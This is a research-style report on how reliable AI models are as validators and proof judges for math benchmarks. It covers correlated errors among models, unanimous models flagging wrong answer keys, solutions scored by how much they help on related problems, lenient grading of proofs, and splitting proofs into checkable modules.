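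GPT-5.4 also has a conflict of interest, because it is both the validator and a contestant. It may be a sensible choice of validator, since it has the highest rating as a solver. But if it makes the same mistake on a problem in both roles, its wrong answer becomes the reference answer. It then gains a point and every solver that was right loses one, even without deliberate favouritism. Reading the other models' reasoning may help it correct the mistake, but can also lead it to a wrong answer.

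### How much the validators' agreement shows

Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the validator's work on 414 problems, and the two validators agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because both validators kept almost every problem.

Suppose each validator excluded 1.9% of the problems, which is the rate in the full run. They would then agree on about 96.3% of the problems by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.33. Each would exclude about eight problems, but only three of them would be the same. Kappa would be higher, at about 0.5, if all 11 exclusions in the full run had come from these 414 problems. Either way, the validators would often disagree about which problems are defective.

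The two validators chose the same answer on 99.4% of the problems they both kept. They differed on two problems, and a hand check showed that each validator had been wrong once. Both errors disappeared when Xu and colleagues ran each validator two more times and took the most common answer, so these were random slips, which repetition can fix. Xu and colleagues report no hand check of the roughly ten disputed exclusions, or of any answer on which the validators agreed. If both models consistently made the same error, it would have counted as agreement.

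Gemini is also a poor test of neutrality, because it competes in the benchmark and has the highest overall rating. Both validators read the solvers' answers and reasoning, so they did not work from separate evidence.

Research on medical questions suggests that agreement is weaker evidence when models have seen one another's work. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), letting models consult one another made unanimous answers more common but less accurate. Unanimous answers were right 79% to 86% of the time before consultation, depending on the setup, and 73% to 74% of the time afterwards. A validator that reads other models' work is in a somewhat different position, but its agreement with them is still weaker evidence than if it had solved the problem alone.

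### Why shared errors defeat a vote

If three models each answer 10% of problems wrongly and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of problems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Even then, they will rarely give the same wrong answer.

Now suppose that 4% of the problems mislead all three models, and that their other errors are unrelated. Each model is still wrong on 10% of the problems. The results for 1,000 problems would be roughly as follows.

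| | Unrelated errors | Shared trap on 4% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 791 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 40 |
| Some right, some wrong | 270 | 169 |

With the shared trap, all three models are wrong together 40 times as often. They also agree more often, on about 83% of problems instead of 73%. A builder who looked only at agreement would therefore trust the group with the shared trap more.

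The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is about 0.38, which is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine models judging how one statement relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been unrelated, fewer than one such item would be expected.

The paper's title comes from a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

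k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number approaches a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 judges, even when all ten agreed. When two judges were trained in the same way from different random starting points, the second added only 0.11 of a judge.

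A common remedy is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this can disappoint. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both err on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were unrelated, and on 5% if the better judge erred only where the other did. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%. Under the formula, choosing a more accurate judge can reduce shared errors more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the other judge's.

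Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false statements. They compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This suggests that choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard for a benchmark, and inadvisable if the less familiar model is also less accurate.

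They also propose a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the truth, by asking both judges about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The check therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, which can be close to zero for judges that rarely contradict themselves.

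### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, carried out one of the largest measurements of how often models make the same mistakes. They used the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another, all to multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

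On the smaller leaderboard, Stanford's HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. This is a problem for benchmark builders, who want the most accurate models as judges.

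However, two models with nothing else in common may still choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because a good multiple-choice question has a wrong option designed to tempt people. Open-ended mathematics problems have no options to choose from, so unrelated slips almost never produce the same number. Matching answers are therefore much stronger evidence than on multiple-choice questions that neither model slipped. They are weaker evidence that the models didn't both make the same mistake, such as using a standard formula that doesn't apply to the problem.

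Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a different measure. Their measure uses the same formula as kappa, but calculates the agreement expected by chance from the two models' accuracies.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions, and they will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 78%, the measure is about 0.37. (The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its first choice.)

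Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

In the same study, nine judge models marked the open-ended answers of 39 solvers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Each judge gave higher marks to solvers that resembled it, even after accounting for the solvers' actual accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen).

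Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they graded solvers against one model's answers instead of the reference answers. This judge overrated solvers less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate solvers, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. Using a strong contestant as the judge, as MathDuels does, is therefore riskiest on problems where another solver is better.

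Both studies tested models that are now old, but newer models still share errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question about an image incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The figure was 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

Models also repeat their own wrong answers, so asking one model many times removes random slips but not a mistake that it makes every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with each model attempting each question it was given 50 times. Ding found that confident errors recurred across models from different companies more often than chance would explain.

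### When the models are right and the answer key is wrong

All these measurements of shared error count a model as wrong when it disagrees with the reference answer. If the reference answer is faulty, two models that find the right answer appear to share an error. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real errors, so faulty reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent ones. Faulty reference answers could therefore explain part of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

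When models agree with each other but not with a benchmark's reference answer, their agreement can be strong evidence that the reference answer is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference answer. The study found that the reference answer was incorrect for 63 of those questions.

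Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the reference answer was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the models' answer nor the reference answer. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected 34 of the 63 errors, and they identified the other 29.

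Even if the reference answer turns out to be right in all six unsettled cases, the models' shared answer was right in 61 of 69, or 88%. All 12 models would then have agreed on a wrong answer against a correct reference in only those six cases, about 0.1% of the 5,406 questions and far below the 4% in the example of the shared trap.

Unanimous models may not be right 88% of the time on other benchmarks, because that rate depends on how common wrong reference answers are compared with shared errors. If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and the models unanimously give the right answer in 40% of those cases, they will raise eight justified objections per 1,000 questions. If shared errors affect only 0.1% of the questions with correct references, the models will also raise about one unjustified objection, so about eight in nine of their objections will be right. If shared errors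 affect 4% of those questions, the models will raise about 39 unjustified objections, and only 17% of their objections will be right.

Medical benchmarks show a similar contrast. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three standard medical benchmarks, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 79% on a much harder expert-level one. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong because the reference answers were faulty, but an extraordinary number of reference answers would have to be faulty to explain the 79%.

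The same paper tested ways of challenging a unanimous answer. Telling the model to act as a devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer overturned only 3% to 6% of the right answers and 14% to 27% of the wrong ones, so most of the errors remained.

Unanimity also misses many wrong reference answers. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 questions whose reference answers MMLU-Redux had already corrected. EconoTimes reports that all 12 models objected to only 34 of those answers, so a rule requiring unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%. A looser rule, such as requiring only ten of the 12 models to agree, would presumably catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

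Agreement is therefore best used to choose what a person should check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the reference answer, and compared it with the original exam materials. This check found two wrong reference answers, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Other flagged questions were hard or depended on an image, and adopting the models' answers to those could have added errors.

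*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions. On 107 questions, none of the models gave the reference answer, and on 94 of these at least eight agreed on the same alternative. An audit judged the reference answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. So the models' agreement often pointed to a real fault, but much less reliably than in the MMLU study.

Voting among judge models works better when the judges can see a correct reference answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 judges compared solvers' final answers, given in conversations about images, with reference answers. The majority verdict matched that of human annotators on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. When all 11 agreed, they matched the human verdict 99.1% of the time. Because the reference answer settles what is correct, the judges' remaining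 errors are mostly individual slips, which a vote can remove.

The MMLU study was so successful because people wrote the benchmark's reference answers, and there is little reason to expect a human copying error to match a mistake that 12 models share. Model-written benchmarks usually lack this advantage. A model that writes a reference answer may make the same mistake as the models solving the problem, so their answers agree and nothing flags the error.

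### Judging a solution by whether it helps with other problems

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* proposes checking a solution by testing whether it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. The test is based on the idea that a correct solution usually contains a method that works on similar problems. It doesn't depend on agreement about the answer or on a judge's opinion of whether the solution looks right.

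The method, called consequence-based utility, gives a model the original problem and one candidate solution as a worked example. The model then attempts a related problem many times. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over the related problems if there are several.

One of the test problems, about a symmetry group known as type D₈, requires counting certain subsets of the group called left cells. There are 11,504 of them. One model-written solution reaches this step but then confuses left cells with irreducible representations, a different kind of object, and answers 170. A related problem is the same question for another group, E₇, where the answer is known. A model that follows the correct D₈ solution should count left cells again, while one that follows the wrong solution is likely to count the wrong objects and miss the known answer.

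The researchers tested the method on 70 research-level problems written by mathematics faculty, who also supplied up to two related problems for each. Each original problem had one expert-written solution and nine model-written ones, four right and five wrong. They compared the method with judge models that read each solution and scored it from 1 to 10, using 64 runs per solution for both approaches.

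With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was right for 76.3% of problems under the new method and 67.2% when the same model acted as an ordinary judge. A random pick would be right about half the time. The new method also raised the chance of scoring a random right solution above a random wrong one from 71.4% to 79.6%. The results with Qwen3-235B were mixed. The top-ranked solution was right for 73.4% of problems under the new method, up from 62.6% with the ordinary judge. But the chance of ordering such a random pair correctly rose only from 69.5% to 71.4%, and the ordinary judge was better at placing right solutions among its top five.

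The biggest difference was in how solutions written by human experts were scored. As an ordinary judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 48.6% of problems. With the new method, the figure was 82.9%. The researchers suggest that judge models give higher scores to long, conventionally formatted answers, whereas experts often write briefly and leave out routine steps.

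The researchers also looked at 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average and the new method had scored below average. About 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, 69% contained incorrect reasoning, and many did both. This helps explain what the judge missed, but it does not show what kinds of wrong solution the new method rewards, because the researchers picked cases where the new method had done better.

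In principle, the method can fail because a helpful solution isn't always correct. A solution with the right approach and an arithmetic slip at the end could give a model everything it needs for the related problem, while a correct solution that depends on a fact about one particular group might help very little. Even in the best result, the score puts about one pair in five in the wrong order, so it is useful for deciding which solutions to read first but not for certifying a reference answer.

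The new method also works only within a range of difficulty. If the related problems are too easy, the model solves them whatever example it sees, and if they are too hard, it fails regardless. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top-ranked solution was right 93.5% of the time when the model acted as an ordinary judge, compared with 85.6% under the new method.

The main practical obstacle is finding related problems with trustworthy answers. The faculty authors received about $600 for each package of problems and solutions, and a benchmark builder who can pay that could have an expert check the original answer instead. So the researchers also tried related problems that a model had written or that came from papers the original source cited. They kept a problem only if three other models, or the model that wrote it and two others, reached the same answer.

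In these tests the new method again beat the ordinary judge by a wide margin, but the researchers had also used a judge model to label which candidate solutions were right, so they treat the result as an illustration, not proof. This shortcut also brings back the original difficulty, because if the models that answer the related problems all share a misconception, a solution that teaches it will get a high score.

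## How do judge models go wrong on proofs?

Many benchmarks use judge models to grade proofs. When researchers compare the judges' verdicts with those of mathematicians, they mostly find that the judges accept too many wrong proofs. On university-level problems, even the strictest judges from 2025 passed about a third of the proofs that experts failed. These errors distort a score more when more of the submitted proofs are wrong.

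### Seven judges and 48 experts

The most detailed comparison is *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). It uses 272 problems in ten subjects from textbooks and qualifying exams, reworded to make recall harder. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements.

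Each proof received a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. 0.9 means a correct proof with a small oversight, and 0.75 means a proof with one contained error. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9.

Seven judge models graded the same proofs on the same scale. Each judge received the problem's rubric, which described what earns each mark. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the experts revised them to match their own standards. The prompt contained no separate reference proof, and the judges had to give the score before the reasons.

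The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, at 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro at 74.1%. GPT-5.2 Pro had the closest average score, 0.830 against the experts' 0.795.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. For every 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3% of the proofs the experts passed and accepted 39.6% of the ones they failed. At those rates, it would pass about 594 good proofs and 128 bad ones, for a total of 722.

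Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, which told judges to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation. It gives the fullest picture of all seven judges:

| Judge and release date | Accepted, of proofs experts failed | Rejected, of proofs experts passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max (January 2025) | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
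| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% |

A judge that passed every proof would be right 67.7% of the time, so Llama's 74.9% is a poor result. The stricter rubric made surprisingly little difference. Under the ordinary rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs and Llama accepted 74.8%. Some of these false acceptances are mild, because a proof with a single contained error counts as a fail. Judges may have rejected some proofs because they correctly applied the stricter rubric, while the experts graded with the ordinary one.

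The judges' leniency also varied by subject. Llama's average score was 0.106 above the experts' overall but 0.36 above in combinatorics, where Qwen's was 0.30 above. The largest gaps in a single subject were 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. But in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine steps that these judges want written out. The figures for single subjects are rough. In combinatorics, for example, the pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, so that subject probably had only 11 problems.

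### False statements

One algebra problem asked solvers to prove a false statement. Some gave a supposed proof that wrongly claimed K[x,y] is a principal ideal domain. K[x,y] is the set of polynomials in two variables, x and y, with coefficients in a field K, such as the real numbers. An ideal is a nonempty set of these polynomials that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any polynomial in K[x,y]. In a principal ideal domain, every ideal consists of the multiples of one element.

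K[x,y] does not have this property. One counterexample is the ideal of all polynomials with no constant term, which includes x and y. If this ideal consisted of the multiples of one polynomial g, then g would divide both x and y, so g would be a nonzero constant. But g is a multiple of itself, so it would have to be in the ideal, which contains no nonzero constants.

The mistake is easy to make because polynomials in one variable do form a principal ideal domain. The experts gave 0 to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's solution and 0.25 to the one from OpenAI's o3-deep-research. Yet nearly all the leading judge models gave 0.9 to solutions that relied on invented properties like this one, and GPT-5.2 Pro's evaluation described the argument as "mathematically sound and well-structured".

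Judges can also penalise a solver for noticing that a statement is false. Another problem asked for a proof that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point) if and only if it has two given properties. One direction of this equivalence is false, and some solvers gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample but gave the solution only 0.75 because the problem had asked for a proof. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it 0.9 for a similar reason.

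Besides deducting marks for the correct part of the argument, DeepSeek-V3 praised the solution for an incorrect part, which claimed to show that the second property alone is equivalent to having one such tree. An expert who graded GPT-5 Pro's solution, which made the same claim, called the claim false and gave that solution 0.25.

Gonzalez and colleagues picked these cases from the judges' written comments and did not count how often such cases occur. The cases still matter for model-written benchmarks, where some statements will be false by accident. A judge with both faults would reward a solver for inventing a proof of a false statement and mark down one that found the statement was false.

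### Style and self-preference

A proof full of symbols can look rigorous even when its logic fails, so Gonzalez and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the density of mathematical typesetting in the proofs. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, so typesetting could account for only about 3% of the variation in their scores. Differences in proof quality alone probably don't explain the pattern, even though better proofs might contain more symbols, because GPT-5.2 Pro, a more accurate judge, showed no significant correlation (−0.036).

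Other examples are more dramatic, though again without a count. Some solvers timed out and output only a restatement of the problem and an error message. The experts gave these outputs 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case with the explanation that the credit was for context and formatting. It also gave 0.25 to coherent proofs of unrelated theorems. These scores are too low for a pass, but they raise a solver's average.

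High accuracy on a test doesn't prove that a judge is ignoring style. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tests a crude rule on proofs that humans had already judged. The rule calls a proof right only if it contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to divide sections.

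Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B (July 2025), on human verdicts. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the correct answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the judge had learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, rather than to check the mathematics better.

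Judges' favouritism towards their own model family seems to be a smaller problem in QEDBench. After adjusting for the experts' scores and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that Gemini scored its own family 0.033 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude, GPT and DeepSeek scored theirs slightly lower.

The choice of judge can change a model's score substantially, though its effect on rankings is less clear. *LemmaBench* (May 2026) had three models judge proofs of the same 120 lemmas from research papers. GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own proofs (41%) and 37 of Gemini 3.1's. Gemini 3.1 accepted 79 of GPT-5.5's proofs (66%) and 83 of its own, which reverses the ranking, but a lead of four lemmas may be chance. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) ranked the two models as GPT-5.5 did, accepting 62 of GPT-5.5's proofs and 53 of Gemini's.

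*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, concludes that models judge their own proofs poorly and other models' proofs well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so counting votes did little to identify doubtful proofs. When one model judged another's proofs, a correct proof got more favourable verdicts than an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time. These results are evidence of overconfidence more than favouritism, and they depend on an automatic grader, itself a Gemini model, to classify proofs as correct or incorrect.

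### When most proofs are wrong

A judge that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the proofs it accepts. Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 (August 2025) to grade 48 proofs that OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B had written for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven.

GPT-5 was therefore right on 41 of the 48 proofs, or 85% (the paper prints 87.2%). But every proof it accepted was wrong. Adding a correct solution to the prompt did not fix this, and neither did a majority vote over five verdicts. The failed vote suggests that GPT-5 tended to repeat these mistakes rather than make them at random.

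The sample is small, and with only two problems the true rate of false acceptance could easily be half or double the observed 15%. But even a modest rate does great damage when correct proofs are rare. Suppose that a solver writes 2,000 proofs and 5% of them are correct. The judge accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones:

- Of the 100 correct proofs, it accepts 95.
- Of the 1,900 wrong proofs, it accepts 285.

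The judge passes 380 proofs, so the solver scores 19% instead of 5%, and only a quarter of the accepted proofs are correct. In general, if a share p of the proofs is correct, and the judge accepts correct proofs at rate a and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

Making the judge better at recognising correct proofs hardly helps. If it accepted all 100 correct proofs, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise only from 25% to 26%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 15% to 7.5% would raise that share to 40%, and cutting the rate to 1% would raise it to 83%.

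The same judge's errors distort the score little when most proofs are correct. If 70% of a solver's proofs are correct, the solver scores 71%, and 94% of the accepted proofs are correct. So a judge that works well on undergraduate exercises may be useless on problems that solvers rarely solve.

Choosing among many attempts makes the problem worse. If a judge accepts 15% of wrong proofs and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 24 wrong attempts about 98% of the time. That figure would be lower if the judge tended to make the same errors on similar proofs. Even so, a system that generates proofs until the judge accepts one may well end up with a wrong proof.

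### A harder test for newer judges

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam level. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. This matters because the first error in a proof is often trivial.

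Kong and colleagues score judges with a balanced F1. If a judge accepts a share t of the valid proofs and rejects a share r of the invalid ones, its score is 100 × 2tr / (t + r). A judge that accepts everything scores 0. They calculate the score once from the verdicts alone and once with a further check of whether the judge gave sound reasons and found the right errors.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | F1, verdict only | F1, with reasons |
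|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the other four are 2026 models that Kong and colleagues tested by July. The best score with reasons is 65.1. The best verdict-only score is 76.0, and that column is the relevant one for a benchmark that needs only a pass or a fail. The two scores differ because judges often reject a wrong proof without finding what is wrong with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs but explained the errors satisfactorily in only 55.8%.

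A model that writes good proofs may still judge them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs in the test, after GPT-5.5, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs it judged. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.2 at both accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones, so newer judges can improve at both.

These error rates are higher than you would expect on an ordinary mix of proofs because Kong and colleagues selected proofs that were hard to judge. They had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts differed. The test therefore measures how well judges assess plausible arguments.

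### Why other tests look better

Some benchmark builders report much better results. LemmaBench describes judge models as reliable for checking both statements and proofs, but its evidence is stronger for statements. In the best case, experts confirmed 96.5% of the statements that Gemini 2.5 Pro (mid-2025) had approved as self-contained.

Even that figure may be too high. GPT-5 cross-checked 254 statements that Gemini had approved. It approved 183, and human reviewers confirmed all of those. The reviewers found only 17 of the other 71 self-contained, so they judged 200 of the 254 (79%) self-contained overall.

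The figures are lower for proofs. In September 2025, experts reviewed 44 proofs that models had accepted when judging their own work. They confirmed 83% of those accepted by GPT-5, 80% by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts reviewed only accepted proofs, so it is unknown how often the judges rejected correct ones. The team expects newer judges to do at least as well but had no expert verdicts on its 2026 rounds.

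The grader in TCS-Bench did better on proofs, matching the experts' labels more than 90% of the time on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs. The grader is Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap 2026 model. It gives four verdicts on each proof, and the proof passes if at least three are favourable.

This grader has the advantages of seeing the published proof and using a prompt that Paparas and colleagues tuned with an automatic procedure. They describe the 100 proofs as held out, but their account suggests that they also tuned the prompt on those proofs, which would make the 90% too optimistic. The wording of a prompt can matter a lot. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave one judge three prompts, between 18% and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, depending on the prompt.

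A reference proof may also reduce the need for an expensive judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave judges a correct proof and a general grading scale, but no problem-specific marking scheme. In May 2026, GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 olympiad solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

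The sample is too small to rank these four, and a judge that failed every solution would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The more expensive judges were also better at ordering solutions by quality. Still, paying a hundred times more did not visibly improve pass-or-fail decisions. Grayzel does not claim that this holds without a reference proof, and cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without one were about 10% less accurate than the best models.

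The tests differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Newest judge | What the judge sees besides the proof | Which proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues | December 2025 | Rubric for the problem | University level, 68% pass | 34% to 72% of failed proofs accepted, under the stricter rubric |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | August 2025 | The problem, and in one trial a correct solution | Olympiad, all wrong | 15% accepted |
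| Kong and colleagues | First half of 2026 | The problem | University level, chosen as hard to judge | 26% to 62% of invalid proofs accepted |
| *LemmaBench* | August 2025 | The lemma and its assumptions | Research lemmas | 17% to 33% of accepted proofs wrong |
| Paparas and colleagues | First half of 2026 | Context and published proof | Research level, half correct | Over 90% of verdicts right |
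| Grayzel | First half of 2026 | Correct proof and grading scale | Olympiad, about 30% pass | 80% to 88% agreement |

The two tests with the best overall agreement both give the judge a correct proof. This probably helps because the judge can see what a full argument needs. But the solver may have taken a different route, which the judge still has to follow. That may be why GPT-5 accepted wrong olympiad proofs even when it had a correct solution.

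Even if a judge is 90% accurate, the share of its accepted proofs that are wrong also depends on how many of the proofs it grades are right. GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68% on TCS-Bench, so most of its proofs were probably right and the judge had fewer chances to accept a wrong one. If only 5% were right, and the judge was 90% accurate on both right and wrong proofs, about two-thirds of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

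### Splitting a proof into parts

One remedy is to give the judge less to check at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of a formal proof but keep ordinary language. The method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and records which other modules it relies on.
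2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the results it relies on are correct.
3. A further call looks at the reported faults and decides which are serious.
4. The method repeats the checks several times, and one run that finds a serious fault is enough to reject the proof.

In one olympiad solution, for example, an early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its opposite, −d. A later step wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set containing 1 and −2 has both signs and no opposite pair. This error is easy to miss in a long proof. When the step is checked in its own module, the judge is given the earlier result next to the claim that misuses it.

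Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with a judge that reads the whole proof. On 200 competition proofs from Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini (2026), both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. On 16 research-level proofs from First Proof, with GPT-5.5, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors that referees had reported, compared with 54% for the whole-proof judge. About three-quarters of the faults each method reported were real. The gain on research proofs is promising but small, about three of the set's 24 errors.

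The hardest test used 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed a specific error. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, although the new one missed fewer. The rewriting can also introduce mistakes or accidentally fix existing ones, so the method can compare the two versions and correct differences before checking.

Simply asking the judge about each step in turn works less well. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried this and required every step to pass, the judge's acceptances became more reliable, but it rejected many more correct proofs. LemmaBench reported a similar result in February 2026. GPT-5 accepted 106 of its own 358 proofs when it read them whole, but only 55 when it judged every step. The team thinks judging every step is too strict because the judge rejects proofs for small imprecisions that a mathematician would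 ignore. Pseudo-formalization is meant to avoid this by deciding at the end which faults matter.

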